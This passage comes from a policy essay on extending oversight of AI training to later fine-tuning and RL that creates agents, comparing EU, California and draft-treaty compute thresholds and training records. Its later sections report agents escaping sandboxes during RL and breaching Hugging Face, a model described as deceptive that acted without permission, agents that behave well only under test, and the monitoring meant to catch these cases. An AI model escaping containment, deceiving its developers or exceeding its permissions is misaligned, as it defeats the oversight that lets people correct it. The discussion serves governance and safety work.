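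Davidson and colleagues also give reasons not to rely on this objection. A method that works in one field often has an equivalent in another, so someone could repeat the process there. Some improvements, such as better planning and error correction, are useful in many fields. Some narrow skills can also be dangerous. They mention a research project that connected an AI system to robotic hardware for synthesising chemicals. These are good reasons to worry about specialist models, but they don't establish that a short fine-tuning phase produces a general agent.

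#### Agents without fine-tuning

Another objection is that turning a model into an agent may not require fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent with a scaffold, a program that repeatedly asks the model what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next question. The scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged.

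The idea of turning a tool into an agent is older than current language models. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced the term "tool AI", as saying that a tool calculates the best action and shows it to the user, while an agent calculates the best action and executes it. If a tool's code calculates and displays the action in separate steps, a programmer only has to replace the display step to make it an agent.

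Scaffolds use extra computing when the model runs. Davidson and colleagues examined one for programming problems that needs no extra training. It explores up to eight levels of partial solutions, generating five candidates at each level and calling the model twice for each candidate, so it uses about 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times as much computing as a single answer.

A rule that covered all later fine-tuning would still let people make agents by putting a model in a scaffold. Fine-tuning remains important because a scaffold can't make an unreliable model reliable at every step, and small error rates ruin long tasks. But fine-tuning's advantage over scaffolding should shrink as models trained on fixed data become more reliable without it.

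### Cheap agents and leading agents

Davidson and colleagues surveyed 14 techniques for improving a finished model, and their results support premise 3. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to produce the same score. Most had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

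Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, is one of their examples. After fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, it beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of Toolformer's pretraining compute, while training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times that pretraining compute. If Toolformer's pretraining had cost $1 million, the fine-tuning would have added about $1,000, and getting the same scores from pretraining alone would have cost more than $20 million.

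These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues used other people's results, and the original papers may have chosen tests that made their methods look good. The estimates also leave out the cost of human labour. Many of the techniques aren't online phases. The closest is the RL stage of InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. That stage took about 0.2% of pretraining compute.

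The survey is also from 2023, before developers began to spend heavily on RL. "Less than 1%" still fits many specialised runs, but not the training behind DeepSeek-R1 or Composer 2.

The best objection to premise 3 is that if frontier agents need enormous RL runs, regulators may be able to see those runs anyway. A threshold of 10,000 GPU hours, for example, would cover DeepSeek-R1-Zero but not the coding and tool-use runs listed with it earlier.

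However, seeing a run is useful only if some rule applies to it. The objection therefore supports extending the rule only to large online phases after the committed run, but doesn't show that the original rule is enough. The size at which a phase becomes worrying could also change. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from the same technique, so a stronger base model might need less fine-tuning to reach a given level, although their survey didn't test this for online phases.

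### Prevention, description and delay

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) want to prevent developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" by forbidding it and strictly controlling the resources needed. In the interview, Cohen accepts a definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. Bengio and Cohen co-wrote both this paper and the one on Scientist AI, so the two papers are not independent support for premise 4.

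Someone could reject premise 4 and still want dataset commitments, because an accurate description of a run can help an auditor. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models with the best available improvements, since the original model's score is only a lower bound on what people could get it to do. An auditor could take certified weights, train a copy in a short online phase and test it. The certificate would help the auditor distinguish what the online phase added from what the model had already learned.

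Davidson and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer, which means taking precautions before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. They cite a 2023 policy from the AI company Anthropic that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks. A model that succeeds 12% of the time on five of ten tasks and never on the others would reach the threshold, even though its average success rate is only 6%. Setting the threshold this low is sensible if a short online phase could raise the 12% success rate to 60%.

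Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to uncover the dangerous tendencies of a sufficiently capable agent. Cohen explains in the interview that an agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it is in use. An auditor who fine-tunes a very capable model to test it might therefore create the kind of system the rule is meant to prevent, and learn little from the test.

#### Buying time

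Even a rule that people can get around may delay agents, and researchers could use the delay to make them safer. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt that delay is always good. Language models that are not agents may be harmless on their own, but the longer they improve before agents arrive, the more capable the first agents built on them will be. The post considers whether it might be better to accelerate research on agents and slow down the models that could do their planning.

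That conclusion assumes that people will build influential agents whatever regulators do, and that weaker agents arriving earlier would be less dangerous overall than stronger ones arriving later. Both assumptions are uncertain, and the second could be false if researchers make good use of the delay. Companies already sell agents, so a new rule could at most slow the development of stronger ones. But the post identifies a real problem with a rule that restricts only the committed run. Developers could keep improving the base model for years, and the last step to an agent would remain short.

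#### Regulating the agent instead

The conclusion of the four-premise argument is also slightly too strong. The premises imply only that *some* rule has to cover agents made after the run. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. The proposal of Cohen and colleagues also concerns a kind of system, which they define without mentioning the data it learned from. Either approach should in principle cover an agent made by fine-tuning, so a government with such a rule would not need to extend the dataset commitment as well.

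#### The premise that matters most

The argument depends most on premise 4, because it determines which agents count as failures. "Such agents" could mean specialised systems that do long tasks in one field, or leading general agents. The evidence for premises 2 and 3 is fairly good for specialised systems but much weaker for leading general agents, since the phases that produce general agents seem to be neither short nor cheap. It would be a mistake to combine the low cost of the specialised systems with the danger of the general ones. Someone who wants to prevent only leading general agents can reasonably doubt that every small fine-tuning run needs regulation, but still has to deal with developers who can afford a large one.

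### Preference tuning and safety repairs

A wider rule that banned all online phases could prohibit too much, because it would affect ordinary assistants as well as agents. For example, InstructGPT's developers first trained it on about 13,000 human demonstrations. They then trained a second network to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and used that network's scores as rewards over 256,000 RL episodes. This was an online phase because the model learned from scores on its own answers. Davidson and colleagues describe the method as standard practice for making models follow instructions.

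A ban on online phases could also affect safety repairs. If a developer discovers that a model gives dangerous advice about chemicals, the developer could train it on a fixed set of good refusals, which could have its own commitment. The developer could also let the model answer difficult questions and reward it for safe answers, but the ban would prohibit this. The developer might then have to choose a less effective repair, or leave the fault in place until the next model.

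The strictest rule in the previous section, which prohibits any reward computed from the model's own output, would even rule out a safeguard proposed by Bengio and colleagues. In the short term, they want to fine-tune an existing model to explain how another system's proposed action might cause harm, so that it can help block dangerous actions. They suggest training it with generative flow networks, which learn to produce candidates with a probability proportional to a reward. These networks learn from candidates they generate themselves, so the reward is computed from the model's own output.

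Supporters of a wide rule can reply that preference tuning is riskier than it seems. Bengio and colleagues list it among the ways that language models become goal-directed and regard current RL safety training as part of the problem. Cohen says in the interview that models trained on human feedback are technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that get their abilities mainly from imitation, which leaves more room for exempting them.

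The most promising distinction is how far ahead the reward makes a model plan. Cohen has proposed a design in which an RL agent talks to a person in a sealed room. When the person wants to leave, they press a button that ends the episode before the door opens. Events outside the room therefore can't affect the reward, and the agent has no incentive to influence them. Preference tuning is similar in one respect, because the episode normally ends after a single answer, whereas a coding agent's reward may depend on the result of hundreds of actions.

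But a rule based only on episode length would be easy to avoid. A developer could divide a 200-step task into 200 one-step episodes and reward each step according to a critic's estimate of eventual success. Every episode would be short, but the model would still learn to choose steps that lead to a distant goal. A workable exemption would have to depend on what the reward measures as well as when the episode ends.

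### Three actors

The argument applies differently to the developer, customers of a fine-tuning service, and people who hold released weights. The table separates the two kinds of agent that premise 4 could refer to. Its entries are inferences from the costs reported in earlier sections.

| Actor | Making a specialised agent | Making a leading general agent | Who can observe the fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
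| Developer in-house | Cheap | Expensive, but possible for the largest companies | The developer's staff |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Cheap, if the service allows it | Limited by what the service offers | The provider |
| Holder of released weights | Cheap, if the model can already use tools | Too expensive for most | Often nobody else |

#### The developer

The developer has the weights, the original data, the practice environments and the computing power. It also has a strong commercial reason to continue training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, argues that companies are making their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Gwern made a similar argument using Amdahl's law. Under that law, if a person's decisions take up half the time in a process, speeding up everything else can at most double the speed of the process.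 Removing the person therefore becomes more valuable as the AI system improves.

Gwern accepts that regulation could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. If he is right, a rule that covers only the committed run would make developers give up an online phase during that run but let them add one afterward. Developers can also afford the long online phases that leading agents seem to require. The argument for covering later fine-tuning is therefore strongest when developers do it, whichever agents the rule is meant to prevent.

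#### The customer

A customer of a fine-tuning service sends examples or a scoring program to a provider, which trains the model on its own computers. The provider keeps the weights and can see what the customer is doing. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor the inputs and outputs of their services and stop risky improvements. A rule on providers could therefore cover fine-tuning by these customers without inspecting each customer separately.

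Allowing only training on fixed examples would not fully prevent interactive learning. Suppose a model succeeds at 10% of a customer's tasks. The customer could run 10,000 attempts, upload the roughly 1,000 successes as examples, and repeat the process with the improved model. This is the repeated-rounds loophole from the previous section. To notice it, the provider would have to compare successive uploads with the model's earlier outputs.

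#### The holder of released weights

Someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them in private, and methods such as WSRL may let them do so without the original data. A rule requiring them to report this fine-tuning would depend largely on their honesty.

The number of people matters as well as the cost. Suppose that 10,000 people have the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of making a dangerous agent within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If a rule stopped all but 100 of them, the chance would fall to about 9.5%. But the people who ignore the rule may be the most determined. If each of the remaining 100 had a 5% chance, the overall chance would be above 99% again.

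Bengio and colleagues expect that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic system into a dangerous agent, and say that regulations and treaties can reduce this risk but not remove it. They suggest that humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent as a defence, if one can be built. Even if the premises are all true, a rule on later fine-tuning may not be enforceable against such actors. The last decision that a rule on the developer can reliably affect is whether to release the weights.

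## Ways to extend oversight to later fine-tuning

Regulators have several ways to notice or limit training after the committed run, because fine-tuning takes chips, most people who fine-tune a model want others to use the result, and developers and fine-tuning services keep the weights on their own computers. These methods work much better for developers and fine-tuning services than for people who hold released weights.

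### Records that follow the weights

The most direct way is to continue the record after the committed run ends, adding an entry for each later change to the weights. An inspector can then follow the entries from the finished model back to the certified weights, and unrecorded fine-tuning leaves a gap in the record. *Training Witnesses* and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* already describe ways to produce such entries for training on documents or examples.

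In an online phase, the developer can't commit to the rollouts in advance but can commit to everything that generates them. The procedure could work like this:

1. Before the first update, the developer publishes hashes of the starting weights, the training program, the practice environment, the tasks and the reward program, along with a rule for generating random numbers.
2. During the phase, the developer saves every rollout with its reward, and publishes a root for each batch before using that batch in an update.
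3. Afterwards, an inspector picks some rollouts, runs the reward program on them again and compares the scores. The inspector also loads the checkpoint that supposedly produced them, checks that it would have chosen the same tokens, and repeats the update.

A language model uses random numbers to sample its tokens. Without a fixed rule for choosing them, a developer could make 10,000 attempts and log only the 512 that show the behavior it wants to strengthen. Every logged rollout would still be genuine. If the random numbers come from a hash of the previous entry, the checkpoint should produce one particular set of 512 attempts, apart from small differences between chips. This procedure is an untested sketch, and those differences could make the comparison difficult.

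The log would take little storage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. If each had 10,000 tokens and each token took 4 bytes, the whole log would take 212 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A coding agent's log would be larger, because the inspector also needs the tools' responses and a copy of each software project.

The environment is a bigger problem, because if an agent can search the live web during training, nobody can commit in advance to what it will find. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training without live internet access as the responsible approach for frontier models. OpenAI's reason is containment, but an isolated environment is also much easier to hash.

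A complete record describes an online phase without limiting it. To restrict agents, a rule would also have to specify which environments and rewards are acceptable, for example by allowing rewards for single answers but not for tasks with hundreds of steps.

A government could require developers to provide these records. A fine-tuning service could produce them automatically for its customers, since it runs their training. Someone who trains released weights in private can avoid keeping a record. Their model then has no valid history, but this matters only to users who ask for one.

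### Compute thresholds for modified models

Compute thresholds are simpler for a regulator because they apply only to training above a certain size, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

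#### The EU's one-third guideline

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission announced guidelines on who has to comply and when (*Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The guidelines are non-binding, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (*EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, 2025).

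Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

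Suppose a company puts DeepSeek-V3 through an online phase that takes 5% of the original compute:

EU line: 3 × 10²⁴ / 3 = 10²⁴ FLOP

Online phase: 0.05 × 3 × 10²⁴ = 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

DeepSeek's final runs for R1 cost about 5% as much as V3 and would have to be nearly seven times as large to reach the EU threshold, so an outside company could probably repeat them without becoming a provider under this test. Cursor's own training was nine times the threshold if it took three times as much compute as the Kimi base, as Cursor's vice president indicated.

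Companies that can't find out or estimate the original compute can use a fallback threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives it as one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for other models. The online phase in the example would exceed the second threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Whether the same run makes a company a provider could therefore depend on whether the original developer had disclosed its compute.

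A proportional threshold also rises with the base model's training compute. If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, someone could spend 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP modifying it before crossing the threshold, and that is 11 times the compute used for V3's entire training. If stronger base models need less practice to become capable agents, the threshold should fall as base models get stronger.

The one-third test applies only to parties other than the model's original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any later training by the original provider, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider's existing duties therefore presumably cover its own fine-tuned versions, however small the changes. Another party whose modification meets the test has duties only for that modification.

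#### California's cumulative threshold

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which a model counts as a frontier model. The total includes the original run and any subsequent fine-tuning or RL, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A base model that took 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations is just below the threshold, but a 5% online phase would bring the total to about 1.02 × 10²⁶ and make it a frontier model. For V3, the same percentage gives a total of 3.15 × 10²⁴, or about 3% of the threshold.

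The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model, so a small company that adds 5% more compute to another company's frontier model would not seem to qualify. Most of the duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so the law leaves out most people who fine-tune released weights. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the audits.

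Oversight may also fail to cover models that a developer never releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company applies the Californian and European rules, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on capability. Such rules could cover an online phase that produces a dangerous agent with too little compute to reach a compute threshold. But Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, which is why they settle for compute. A regulator could use compute to decide who has to test a model and the test results to decide what they may do with it.

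### A draft treaty with a limit on post-training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose much lower limits than the EU or California. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The treaty defines training runs to include fine-tuning, RL and self-play. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so the limits also apply to weights that are already public.

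The table applies all these rules to the 5% online phase on V3.

| Rule | Line | Does a phase of 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP cross it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines | 10²⁴ FLOP for a modification of V3 | No |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including the original training | No |
| Draft treaty: reporting and approval | 10²² FLOP | Yes |
| Draft treaty: ban on post-training | 10²³ FLOP | Yes |

For training runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, the developer would have to submit all its training code and data before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. They would allow only methods on an approved list, and could request checkpoints and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

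Nobody could submit all the data for an online phase beforehand. The inspectors would need something like the record described above, with the environment and reward program submitted first and the rollouts later. The draft's article on training doesn't mention this problem, but the draft leaves many monitoring details to an annex.

#### What the treaty would miss

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, or about 2,800 GPU hours, if used efficiently. At the rate DeepSeek achieved in training V3, the same computation would take about 9,300 GPU hours. The agentic coding run that took about 4,100 GPU hours falls between these figures, so its developers might not have to report it. The agentic run of 288 GPU hours is far below both. The limits would therefore apply to leading general agents but not to most specialised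 agents trained with little compute.

The draft requires clusters larger than 16 H100s to be in monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 H100s elsewhere could reach the post-training limit in 73 days if its owner broke the rules. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find. They accept that people will keep using the 50 to 100 existing models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of which have public weights, and aim to prevent large modifications.

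Verification research has also focused on large runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mainly covers how to detect large pretraining runs, but it predicts that substantial danger will come from post-training or the use of finished models, and that better algorithms will make dangerous runs possible with less compute. If a new RL method needed only a tenth of the compute, an online phase of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would shrink to 5 × 10²² and no longer break the treaty's limit.

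*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses this possibility by studying how inspectors could verify a ban on certain research. One candidate for a ban is work on decentralised training, which could help people combine many small clusters. The study takes no position on exactly which research to ban. That choice would be difficult for online RL, since a more efficient method helps people train a hospital robot as much as a dangerous agent.

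Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a treaty would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Checking which model is in use

Even a perfect training record won't help a customer if the provider runs a different model. An inspector can check for this by running a sample of the provider's logged text through a copy of the certified weights. If the provider used those weights, the probability it logged for each token should be nearly the same as the one the inspector computes. Re-running 1% of the answers takes roughly 1% more computation.

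A fine-tuned model might match the original on most tokens, especially if RL changed only a few decisions. Suppose the probabilities differ noticeably at one token in 200. A 20-token answer has about a 10% chance of including such a token, while a 1,000-token answer has a 99% chance. Long agent transcripts are therefore more useful for telling the models apart than short answers to test questions.

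A dishonest provider could falsify its log, or use the certified model only when it suspects a test. One solution is remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of which files it loaded. The statement has to include any LoRA file. The customer then has to trust the chip's security instead of the provider. Scher and colleagues consider current chips too limited for remote oversight of training and use. They would begin with on-site inspectors, and estimate that robust mechanisms would take another two to five years to develop. A cryptographic proof for every answer would remove the need to trust the chip, but producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer.

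These checks work for developers and fine-tuning services that sell access to a model, but not for someone who runs a modified model on their own computer, because no customer or inspector is there to ask for them.

### Weights that resist fine-tuning

A developer could also try to make released weights hard to modify. During training, it would simulate attempts to fine-tune the model for a forbidden purpose, measure their progress, and adjust the weights so that similar attempts make less progress. This takes extra training and can make the model worse at ordinary tasks. So far, such protections have generally not worked well against people determined to fine-tune the model.

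The approach is attractive because the protection stays with every copy of the weights. But it seems better suited to blocking specific knowledge than to blocking agency. Planning, using tools and recovering from errors are useful in almost every job, so a model that couldn't learn to do them better would also be a poor basis for harmless products.

### Developers' own gates

OpenAI changed its rules for RL after some of its agents escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models intended for deployment. The company also put its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

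OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training that involves tools if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers, so it would add about $200,000 to a run whose rollouts cost $1 million to generate.

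There is some evidence that the monitoring works. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). In the original incident, the agents didn't breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours later. A replay of a known incident is an easy test, but in September the system also flagged a new incident, a model's escape to the live internet, within 15 minutes.

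#### Safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk backed by evidence, like those used in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines require someone outside the training team to write a dissenting report, and the team has to respond to it. Senior leaders then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

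OpenAI also recommends keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These transcripts are a large part of what an RL record would need. Outsiders could rely on them only if OpenAI also published their hashes during the run. The guidelines cover only RL training, not the deployment of the finished model.

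By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. On November 16, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). The assessors can receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

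OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a gate can be effective without any law. The company withheld the model in September because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further RL runs, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. More RL is a sensible way to repair a model, but it means each new online phase needs its own review.

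OpenAI can relax its own rules, and its competitors don't have to adopt them. The ten practices that three U.S. federal agencies issued in October for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation are also voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Company gates are still valuable because they can stop a run while it is in progress and the developer's staff can see things that no outside inspector currently can.

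### Harmless fine-tuning and private copies

Most fine-tuning is probably harmless, and a fixed cost for each review would fall hardest on the smallest projects. A review that took $1,000 of staff time would add about 0.3% to the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1, but it would nearly double the cost of the $1,150 agentic run. It would cost about 2,000 times as much as training the product recommendation model, which took 48 cents.

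Automatic screening is cheaper but produces many false alarms. Suppose one fine-tuning job in 10,000 is an attempt to build a dangerous agent, and a screening program catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of a million jobs, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so staff would have to examine about 111 harmless jobs for every dangerous one. Some customers would wait weeks for approval or give up.

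It would be more reasonable for services to keep automatic records of every job and reserve human review for large RL runs and for jobs that reward long sequences of actions. A clinic that trains a model on a fixed set of example letters would then have almost nothing to do, because the record would show that the model never acted during training. The draft treaty similarly exempts runs below 10²² FLOP and lets its technical body grant other exemptions for purposes such as medical technology and safety evaluations.

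This approach is least effective for released weights. A developer or a fine-tuning service has staff whom an inspector can question, logs to examine and a business that a regulator can suspend. When someone fine-tunes a private copy, inspectors can monitor only the chips, and training a specialised agent takes very few of them. The 16-chip cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could complete an agentic run of 288 chip-hours in 18 hours. A limit low enough to prevent this would also affect students, hobbyists and small companies, and would still be hard to enforce. If inspectors found a dangerous fine-tuned model, they could not recall copies that its maker had already shared.

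Regulators have more influence if the holder offers the modified model to the public, because the EU guidelines could then apply to a large modification. Customers could also ask for a training record. Someone who wants a dangerous agent for private use can avoid both checks.

The table shows how far each method extends oversight to later fine-tuning. Some entries are inferences from how the rules work, because few of these methods have been tried on fine-tuned agents.

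| Method | Developer | Customer of a fine-tuning service | Holder of released weights | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record of every update | Yes, if the law requires it | Yes, through the provider | Only voluntarily | Storage and re-running samples |
| EU one-third guideline | Existing duties continue; the one-third test does not apply | Only for very large modifications | Only for very large modifications, if regulators learn of them | Duties for the modification |
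| SB 53 | Yes, above the compute threshold; most duties also depend on revenue | Rarely | Rarely | Compliance by large companies |
| Draft treaty | Yes, above 10²² FLOP | Yes, above 10²² FLOP | Large runs only | Inspections and lost benefits of AI |
| Checks on the model in use | Yes | Yes, through the provider | Not for private use | Re-running samples or secure chips |
| Weights that resist fine-tuning | Little effect, since it can keep an unprotected copy | Possibly | Yes in principle, but weak so far | Extra training and possibly lower performance |
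| Company gates | Yes, at companies that adopt them | Only if the company extends them to its service | No | Delays, staff time and monitoring |
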